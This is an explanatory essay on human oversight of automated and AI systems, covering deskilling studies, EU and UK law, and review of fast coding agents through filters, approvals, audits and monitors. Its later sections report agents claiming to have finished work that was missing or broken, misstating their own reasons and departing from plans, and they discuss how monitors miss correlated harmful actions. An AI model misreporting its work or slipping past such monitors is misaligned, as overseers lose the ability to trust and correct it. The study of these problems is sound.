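Even a well-trained overseer may lose her knowledge of a task if a machine does it for her. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the human operator unreliable. But they leave her the tasks they could not automate, and they ask her to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She is therefore left with some of the hardest work, and has to do it when something has already gone wrong.

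Operators who only monitor an automated system don't get the practice they need to take over from it. Manual skill declines without use, and people retrieve knowledge quickly only if they use it often and see the results. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced when she has to intervene. Bainbridge observed that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they acquired by running it manually, which later operators will not have had the chance to learn. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

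Bainbridge's argument is also a reason to expect that the loan clerk will become less discerning as the bank's system improves, even though she will need to be more discerning.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies this argument to AI. It asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them stops noticing strategic omissions. It also claims that many of today's overseers could no longer do their work without the AI, but offers no measurements. The claim needs evidence because reviewing is also a kind of practice. A lawyer who reads a thousand contracts closely may get better at spotting omissions.

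### Skills lost and skills never learned

To the immediate and habituation effects of an AI system, Wang and Baiocchi add a "skilling effect":

skilling effect = unaided performance after using the system − unaided performance without ever having used it

A negative value means that people have lost skill by using the system. To measure it, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who never had the system.

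The best-known study of skill loss, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has no control group. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began to use AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

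This is what Bainbridge would have predicted, and it is alarming if the AI caused it. But other changes over the winter could have contributed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the AI's help or, more simply, the patients or the working conditions had changed. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could not compare these doctors with colleagues who had never used the AI.

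Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand pupils in all, to practise mathematics with a chatbot like ChatGPT, with a tutoring version or with neither. The tutoring version gave teacher-written hints instead of answers. On the practice problems, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the unaided pupils, and those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the unaided pupils, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

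Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), found a similar drawback among 52 mostly early-career programmers learning an unfamiliar library. Those randomly given an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the rest, and did not finish the work significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code does not work). The unaided programmers made more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. Some people with the assistant did well, especially those who asked it to explain ideas, but participants chose how to use it, so those who did well may simply have been keener to learn.

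Because the researchers assigned the AI at random in both experiments, they can attribute the lower scores to it. The pupils and programmers failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had, and the tests came too soon to show whether they would catch up. Failing to learn may be a greater worry for oversight than losing a skill. Bainbridge's first operators could rely on their old skills, but a programmer who learns with an assistant from the beginning may never develop them.

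Some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. The pilots' handling of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments had held up fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The study had no pilots who had never used automation, so it can't show that automation caused these weaknesses. But they are weaknesses in thinking, which makes up nearly all of the work of most AI overseers. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that people who routinely hand work to AI show small to moderate declines in awareness of their own thinking and in the accuracy of their judgments.

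### Remedies and their costs

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The simplest remedy of the first kind is to make overseers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this design and two related ones, which made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, the three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

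People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells, the medical students and the people identifying aircraft all answered before they saw any advice, and some still abandoned correct answers for wrong ones. Judging first does reliably produce a record of how far the AI moved each person, which an employer can use to show overseers their own tendency to defer. Doing the whole task each time also keeps overseers in practice, but it uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save, so an organisation may prefer to require it for a random sample of cases, perhaps one in ten.

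Planted errors provide another kind of record. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and count how many the screeners report. In laboratory searches, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In later experiments, short periods of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report rare targets later.

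A bank could do the same by taking files of borrowers who repaid their loans and presenting them to the clerk as refusals. If it mixed 100 such errors into 1,000 real decisions and she caught 70, her true detection rate would probably be between about 61% and 79%. But if 5% of the real decisions were wrong, the planted ones would raise the error rate she sees to about 14%. That might make her more suspicious than usual, so the test could overstate how many errors she normally catches, and she might override more correct decisions. The bank would have to remove every planted decision before it reached a customer. The test would also cover only the kinds of error its designers had thought of.

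Simulators let people practise on failures too dangerous or too rare to meet at work, but their weakness is predictability. Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies they regularly practised. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when the emergencies came as they usually did in practice, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies came unexpectedly. When trainees know which problem is coming, they practise the response but get little practice in noticing that something is wrong, which is most of an overseer's job. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators need general strategies as well as drills. An organisation has to pay for the simulator, for people to write new surprises and for the hours staff spend away from work.

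The last remedy is regular work without the tool. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, and the World Economic Forum wants employers to require structured practice without AI, as airlines do for pilots. If the tool is good, results will be worse while it is off. At the detection rates in the Swedish screening trial, a programme that screened 100,000 women and switched the AI off for a tenth of them might find 14 fewer cancers. Radiologists could practise on old scans instead, which would take up their time but put no patient at risk.

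It is unclear how much unaided work is enough. At the centres in the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If they did lose skill, they lost it within three months despite this frequent practice, so an hour a week of unaided work would probably not prevent the loss. Their performance may also have fallen for another reason, in which case the study doesn't support adopting unaided practice as a remedy.

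### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have always let old skills go, usually with good reason. Few accountants can do long division quickly, and this doesn't hurt their clients. Keeping up an old skill also takes time that a doctor could use to learn a new one. If she finds more cancers with AI than she ever did alone, and the AI is always available, it may not matter to her patients that she has become worse at working without it.

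This objection holds where nobody relies on the person to take over and the tool's mistakes will be discovered in some other way. A calculator seldom fails, and an accountant who has mistyped a number can often tell because the total is absurd. She needs to know roughly how large the answer should be, but she doesn't need long division. Checking often takes less skill than doing the work, so an organisation can let part of a skill lapse and maintain the rest.

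Which part of a skill to protect depends on the job. A programmer who oversees AI-written code may not need to remember the exact form of every command, but she does need to be able to work out why a program fails, the ability that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The loan clerk needs to be able to judge an applicant's file, but not to calculate the score. A radiologist can let less of her skill lapse, because recognising tumours is both her job and her way of checking the AI, and a cancer that they both miss may not be noticed until the patient falls ill. A person who is expected to take over from the machine, such as a pilot, needs the whole skill and must be able to use it at short notice.

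Overseeing AI agents also takes skills that people did not learn in the old job. Verí lists several, including limiting what an agent may access, reviewing its plan before it changes anything, and noticing when new evidence has made the plan wrong. The overseer must then decide whether to let the agent continue, narrow its task, restore an earlier state, restart it or call for help. She must also ask for evidence that the work is done, since an agent's own report that it ran the necessary checks does not prove that it did. Among 24 studies on measuring competence with AI, Verí found no validated test that covers all of these skills in one person. Employers who certify that an overseer has attended a course on AI agents therefore still have no established way to test whether she can supervise one.

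## What the law asks of human overseers

Employers have no validated test of whether someone can supervise an AI agent, but European law will soon require many of them to appoint competent overseers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The bank's loan-scoring system is one of them. The company that developed it (the "provider") and the bank that uses it (the "deployer") share responsibility for overseeing it.

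### Duties of the provider and the deployer

The provider's duty concerns design. Under the text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, it must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it during use. It can put safeguards into the system itself, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, and these must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to

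- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

This list would give Wiener's bottle-maker the information he lacked as well as a switch. But the provider only has to make oversight possible, and it has met that duty even if the bank puts an untrained clerk in front of a well-designed screen.

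The item on automation bias is especially modest because it covers only awareness of the tendency, not resistance to it. A provider might claim to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, although such a warning failed in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The bank controls much of the context, including how many files the clerk must clear in an hour.

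A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception may remove the second check in cases where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

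*Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the bank itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority matters most for the clerk who sees that a score is wrong but is afraid to override it. The article doesn't specify how a deployer should demonstrate any of these qualities. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

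Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A bank that complies with the governance rules in financial services law automatically fulfils the duty to monitor.

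These articles give the loan applicant less than they give the bank. The provider must supply a system that the bank's staff can oversee, and both companies answer to public authorities. The bank must tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about her. Article 86 of the Act entitles many people in her position to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives her a right to have a competent person reconsider her file.

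### The 2026 amendment

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. According to its preamble, the reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new dates depend on what an AI system does and when it reached the market.

| High-risk system | When oversight duties begin |
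|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system for private organisations, with no significant change of design | Never |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable in November 2025. The duties would have started some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament wanted fixed dates, and the final regulation sets them. Companies can now plan for a known date, but if the standards are late again, either companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to postpone the duties a second time.

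The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design would not have to meet the Act's high-risk duties for it. The exemption also covers copies sold later if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the deadline. This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes. Developers revise most software often, so the number of exempt systems will depend on which updates count as significant.

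The amendment also softened the duty on AI literacy, which had applied since February 2025 to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Article 4 of the original *EU AI Act* required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Commission proposed removing this duty from companies; instead, the Commission and member states would encourage them to train people. Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies. Under the compromise, companies must take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

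According to the preamble to the European Union's amendment, the old duty burdened companies, particularly smaller ones, and did not suit every provider and deployer. The evidence on training partly supports this change, because self-ratings poorly predict tested literacy and general courses have not clearly made overseers better at catching errors. A "sufficient level" of literacy was therefore hard to measure and might not have helped much. The more relevant duty remains in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. Until December 2027, however, the bank has only the weaker duty under Article 4, so it could give its clerk a general introduction to AI without teaching her how its own scoring goes wrong.

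### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions when it needs them for a contract, when the law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

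The word "solely" creates a loophole. If a clerk approves every refusal without reading the file, the bank may claim that a person made the decision and that Article 22 does not apply. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that the person's involvement must be more than token and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank therefore cannot rely on a clerk's approval to avoid Article 22 if the score in effect decides the outcome.

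The AI Act does not have this loophole, because a bank that adds a clerk still has a high-risk system and must meet the duties in Article 26. But a person can invoke the GDPR herself, whereas the AI Act's oversight duties are enforced mainly by regulators. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) questions whether human involvement under these laws is meaningful or merely symbolic, and suggests that the EU reconsider the matter as it simplifies its technology law. The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

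Britain kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British law now treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Organisations may make significant decisions this way in most cases, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them give their views, have a human intervene and contest the outcome. Computer Weekly reports that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's outlook on AI had "decimated" people's protections. This is too strong, since safeguards remain, but people now have to use them after the decision, and can do so only if they know that a computer made it.

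The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, it concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions with significant effects without realising it. An employer who wrongly believes that its recruiters are meaningfully involved will not offer applicants the safeguards for such decisions.

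In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for stronger safeguards. The committee accepts that having a person present is not enough, and wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the AI's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Tom Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, argues that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Independence may be harder to secure, since some people abandon a correct answer for an AI's wrong one even when they have judged the case first.

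The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants to move responsibility towards developers. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it complains that large technology companies are too free to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. Laux and Ruschemeier make nearly the opposite complaint about the AI Act. The two complaints are compatible, because developers are best placed to correct a misleading screen and employers to correct an impossible workload. A law that binds only one of them will leave some causes of poor oversight untouched.

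Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) lists the committee's other proposals, which include pre-release approval for some high-risk systems and a single independent oversight body. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government has not committed to an AI bill or such a body, but will keep the existing framework under review.

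### Green's critique

Requirements like these may do harm if people cannot fulfil them. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. According to Crick's summary of the argument, the policies often rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably.

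Green also claimed that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that is often wrong about who is committing fraud. If the software decided alone, critics would probably object to its error rate. Once the agency promises that an official will review every case, the software looks acceptable, although it is no more accurate and the official may catch few of its mistakes. The agency and the vendor can then blame the official for the mistakes she misses, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

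The experiments on overseers support the first claim, with exceptions. Child-welfare staff who had independent information noticed wrong scores, so "cannot reliably" describes many oversight arrangements but not all. The claim about legitimacy has less direct support. People feel more comfortable with AI when a person is involved, but this doesn't show that agencies would have rejected particular systems without an overseer to point to. Some would have rejected them, while others might have automated the decision completely and left the public with even less protection.

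Green proposed that governments shift the burden of proof to the agency, not that they remove the overseer. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. It could proceed only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved the justification. To answer doubts about its software, the welfare agency would have to show that officials can find the software's errors, rather than just promise that an official will check it.

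This would address Green's own objection, but an agency cannot easily measure how officials work with a system it has not yet adopted, so it would have to rely on a trial with old cases. The current procedure may also be worse than the software, and people would then suffer from the procedure's mistakes while the agency gathers evidence. A fair comparison would therefore include the decisions officials now make without an algorithm.

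### Requiring tests of oversight

Private companies could face a similar requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical evaluations of whether oversight is effective. An authority using a checklist might ask whether the bank's system has an override button and whether the clerk has taken a course. These questions are easy to answer, but the bank's careful and hasty imaginary clerks could both pass.

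To test whether oversight improves decisions, as the EDPS requires, an authority would have to compare outcomes with and without the clerk. A small test can be inconclusive. Suppose the careful clerk reviews 100 wrong decisions and 200 right ones, and overrides 70 of the wrong ones and 4 of the right ones. Her false-alarm rate is 2%, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Her 70% hit rate would then be only 14 times her false-alarm rate. It has to be more than 19 times as high for her to reduce errors when the system is wrong 5% of the time, so the test would not prove that she helps.

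If she raised 40 false alarms on 2,000 right decisions, her true false-alarm rate would probably be below 2.8%, and she would pass. The mix of right and wrong files would also be close to what she sees at work. But at five minutes a file, the test would take her about 175 hours, more than four working weeks. The bank could split the files among ten clerks and learn whether they help as a group, but it wouldn't learn which of them help.

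Even a good test of error detection would miss some reasons for having a person there. Crootof and colleagues' *Humans in the Loop* (2023) distinguishes several roles people play in such systems, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, answering for them and slowing them down. A caseworker who explains a refusal and tells the applicant how to appeal is useful even if she finds no errors. The authority would need to know which role the law intends before deciding what to test.

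Defenders of the current law can add that a duty is useful even if nobody proves that oversight works. When a manager complains about overrides, the clerk can answer that the law requires the bank to give her that authority. The advisory group that could not change Ofqual's use of its grading algorithm had no such argument. The duties to keep logs and report serious incidents also leave a record for investigators, who would otherwise have to rely on what the organisation chose to tell them.

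The reply is sound but incomplete, because a legal text may not reassure a clerk whose manager controls her promotion. The records have limits too. An employer that deletes its hiring logs after the minimum six months will have none to show an auditor who discovers a pattern of discrimination a year later, although the Act requires longer storage where the system's purpose makes it appropriate. Logs may also show what the system recommended but not whether the overseer was right to accept it. They could still help an authority decide where an expensive test is worthwhile. A log with no overrides in 10,000 decisions would be a reason to test the overseer but not to fine her employer, since she may be right to accept every recommendation from a very accurate system.

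## Systems that act too fast or too often for review

An AI agent can log 10,000 decisions in a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 333 hours, or an eight-hour day for 42 people, and few organisations would buy an agent that needed that many reviewers.

Most organizations would use a filter to pick out suspicious actions. If the filter sends 1% of 10,000 actions to a person, she has 100 to review, which takes 3.3 hours at two minutes each. If 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and the filter flags 80% of those, two harmful actions go unreviewed.

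She probably won't stop all eight, either. The numbers in the table are daily averages, assuming reviewers are as good as the bank's careful clerk, who overrides 70% of the wrong decisions she sees and 2% of the right ones.

| What people review | Hours of work | Harmful actions they see | Harmful actions they stop | Harmless actions they block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 333 | 10 | 7 | 200 |
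| 1% chosen by the filter | 3.3 | 8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 1% chosen at random | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 2 |

The filter preserves most of the benefit of full review for a hundredth of the work. It also spares nearly 200 harmless actions, because harmful ones make up 8% of what the reviewer sees instead of 0.1%. But this depends on the filter catching 80% of harmful actions, which the reviewer cannot check from her own work. If it flagged only three of the ten harmful actions, she would still spend 3.3 hours reviewing and still stop a couple of them, and she would not know that the other seven had gone through without her review.

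Hiring more reviewers allows more actions to be checked, but each review still takes just as long. An agent that works around the clock at this rate acts every 8.6 seconds, so it takes about 14 more actions during a two-minute review. Wiener's point about time scales applies because a two-minute review can't prevent damage that becomes irreparable after one minute, however many reviewers there are. The agent could wait for approval before each action, but it would then lose most of the speed its owner paid for.

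### What developers check, skip and miss

Software developers already work with agents like this. While writing and changing programs, a coding agent also runs commands, reads files and connects to other services. These actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a developer who reads only the code will miss the damage.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the whole sample, 36% often approved access to the internet or connected tools without close review, and 21% often did so when agents wanted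 to read passwords or other sensitive files.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved most types of action more freely than others. Awareness probably does not make people careless. People who hear about incidents may work in places where agents do more and request approval more often.

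The survey relied on developers' own accounts, and its sample was not representative. Approving an action without close review is not always a mistake, since an agent in a sandbox (an environment cut off from other systems) can do little harm whatever command it runs. The survey is better evidence that reading code and approving actions are separate habits, and that an employer who checks only whether developers read code knows little about how they approve actions.

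Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and suggests that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most of the requests were probably harmless and attentive users would have approved them too. Anthropic has since made a mode with fewer interruptions the default on several plans. It has a commercial interest in doing so, and reports that business customers who adopted the mode submit about 25% more code changes.

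New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues, citing the same usage data, report that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop), which is safe only if they notice trouble in time.

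In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and found that the developers rarely watched their agents work. Before the agent started, they restricted it, agreed on a plan with it and divided the job into small tasks. Afterwards they reviewed the result, but with shortcuts. They treated the plan as a true account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. When they did not know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

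Each shortcut saves time when the agent has done well, but hides any mistakes it has made. An agent can depart from its plan, and code can pass every test and still be broken. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying habit, because that is where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. The interviews, held in the summer of 2025, concerned fairly small tasks, for which a glance at the end may be enough. In the 2026 survey, 57% of developers said they watch their agents' output and step in when needed. Practice may have changed since the interviews, or developers may overstate how closely they watch.

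None of these studies counted the errors that developers missed. Wu and colleagues report on problems developers noticed, with 41% saying that an agent often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Developers worry more about errors they would not notice. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern.

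In a 2026 incident, a human reviewer rejected harmful code, but the UK AI Security Institute afterward warned against relying on such vigilance.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a guide for organisations that use AI agents. IMDA writes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks before they start, require human approval at significant points, test and monitor their agents, and explain users' responsibilities to them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

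The measures give people more time to act, but in different ways. Limits and approvals can prevent problems, reversible actions leave longer to repair damage, and monitors help people notice problems sooner. People still need to understand the agent, but each measure changes what they must know and when.

#### Limits on what the agent may touch

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires. For instance, a coding assistant that already has the latest documentation may not need to search the web. In revised guidance published in May, IMDA advises organisations to make a forbidden tool unavailable rather than just telling the agent not to use it, since the agent may not follow the instruction.

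Before an agent starts, the person setting its limits must know what the task requires, what each tool can access, and what the tools can do together. Permission to read customer files and permission to send email may both look reasonable, but an agent with both can email the files to a stranger. Enforcing the limits doesn't require anyone to follow individual actions, but someone must reconsider them whenever the agent gets access to a new system.

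#### Approval before irreversible steps

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Developers want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Of the 21 users surveyed for *Hedwig*, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

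The approver has to understand what an action will do when the request arrives. IMDA advises keeping requests short and clear instead of sending long logs. That saves time, but if the agent writes the summary, the approver is relying on the system she is supposed to be checking. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his or her agent was confidently wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time.

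The people who design the checkpoints need different knowledge, and they need it earlier. They have to know which actions are irreversible, which may depend on other systems. Suppose the designers let an agent change a supplier's bank details in a database without approval, because anyone can change them back. If another program pays invoices from that database every night, a mistake is reversible only until the next payments go out.

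Checkpoints also have to be rare. If 5% of the agent's 10,000 daily actions needed approval, spending two minutes on each would take nearly 17 hours. IMDA therefore recommends auditing the approvers as well as the agent, and in May it added that organisations could monitor override rates and response times. Response times are probably more informative, because someone who approves a complicated payment in two seconds has not read the request.

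#### Actions that people can undo

The May version includes an example from Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but can act only after an engineer approves. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer audits some of the automated requests biweekly.

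Dayos lets the agent act alone on the first group because it considers every action in it reversible. This is doubtful, since the group includes requests for access, and withdrawing wrongly granted access can't make someone forget the confidential files they have read. Before deployment, people need to know how long each kind of mistake stays reversible. Afterwards, they need to learn of each mistake within that time, and a biweekly audit may be too late. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licensing costs, but the example gives no error rate for the agent.

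#### Sampling and audit afterwards

People can use a random audit to estimate how often an agent goes wrong, but the audit will seldom catch a particular mistake. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and an auditor checks 100 at random. She will see a harmful action about once every ten days. After a month, the agent will have taken about 300 harmful actions, and there is still a 5% chance that she has seen none of them. Sampling is a poor protection against serious harm, but it is one of the few ways to find out what a filter misses, because the sample includes actions that the filter did not flag.

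An auditor can review an agent's actions days later, without knowing how the agent reached its decisions. But she needs to be able to recognise a harmful action from the record, so someone has to decide beforehand what to record. Only 20% of the developers in the 2026 survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

#### Monitors that alert people

IMDA suggests automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failures to use a tool. It also mentions using statistical methods to find unusual behaviour and agents to monitor other agents. A monitor can check every action at the agent's speed, but its designers must know in advance which signs of trouble it should look for. The person who receives an alert must know what has happened and how to stop it, possibly within seconds. Someone must also keep checking how much the monitor misses, for instance by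 planting harmful actions in a test environment.

A second monitor may help less than it appears to. If two monitors each flag 80% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%, which is two harmful actions every five days in the example. If they miss the same actions, they still miss two every day. Two agents that run on the same model are likely to miss some of the same actions. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. That confidence is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

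A person may complement an AI monitor better than a second AI monitor would. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how people supervise coding agents, developers handed review to agents more than any other supervisory task. Some still reviewed the work themselves after several rounds of agent review because they thought agents and people catch different types of errors.

#### Leaving the agent out

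The final alternative to reviewing an agent is not to use one. Dayos handles a tenth of its requests without an agent, and IMDA notes in the May version that a conventional program with fixed steps may serve some purposes better. An opinion piece in Digi.no, a Norwegian technology publication, argues that abstaining is sometimes the most responsible choice.

This requires people to know the least while the work is under way, but they still need to know enough beforehand to see that the other safeguards would fail. They also need to know how well people do the job without the agent, since an overworked engineer may make more mistakes with security settings than the agent would. Tests before a model's release may provide some of the evidence. The answer can change, and Dayos plans to reconsider some of the excluded requests as safeguards improve.

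### When a slow reviewer makes things worse

Some critics think human review of fast systems is often worse than useless. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that coding agents can now meet every stated goal of code review automatically, faster and at a larger scale than people can. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced.

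Agents can find bugs, but they cannot meet every goal of review, because one purpose of reading code is for the people responsible for it to understand it. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read every line because coworkers make decisions that depend on the developer knowing how the code works. Of the 21 users surveyed for *Hedwig*, 12 worried about no longer understanding their own code.

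The case against slow reviewers is stronger where delay itself does harm. Suppose a bank's software detects a thief emptying an account but must wait two minutes for a clerk's approval before freezing it. Even if the clerk is an excellent judge of fraud, the customer loses the money during the wait.

A reviewer can also do harm by making everyone else less careful. Engineers may leave an agent's permissions broad because they believe someone checks each action. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* concludes that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than clearly having no control. It cites an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object, even though they had the final say.

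These objections count against asking a person to review decisions she cannot keep up with, but not against other forms of human control. The bank could let the software freeze an account at once, since a freeze is easy to reverse, and have the clerk decide whether to lift it. People would still control the system, because they would have decided in advance what it may do alone and for how long.

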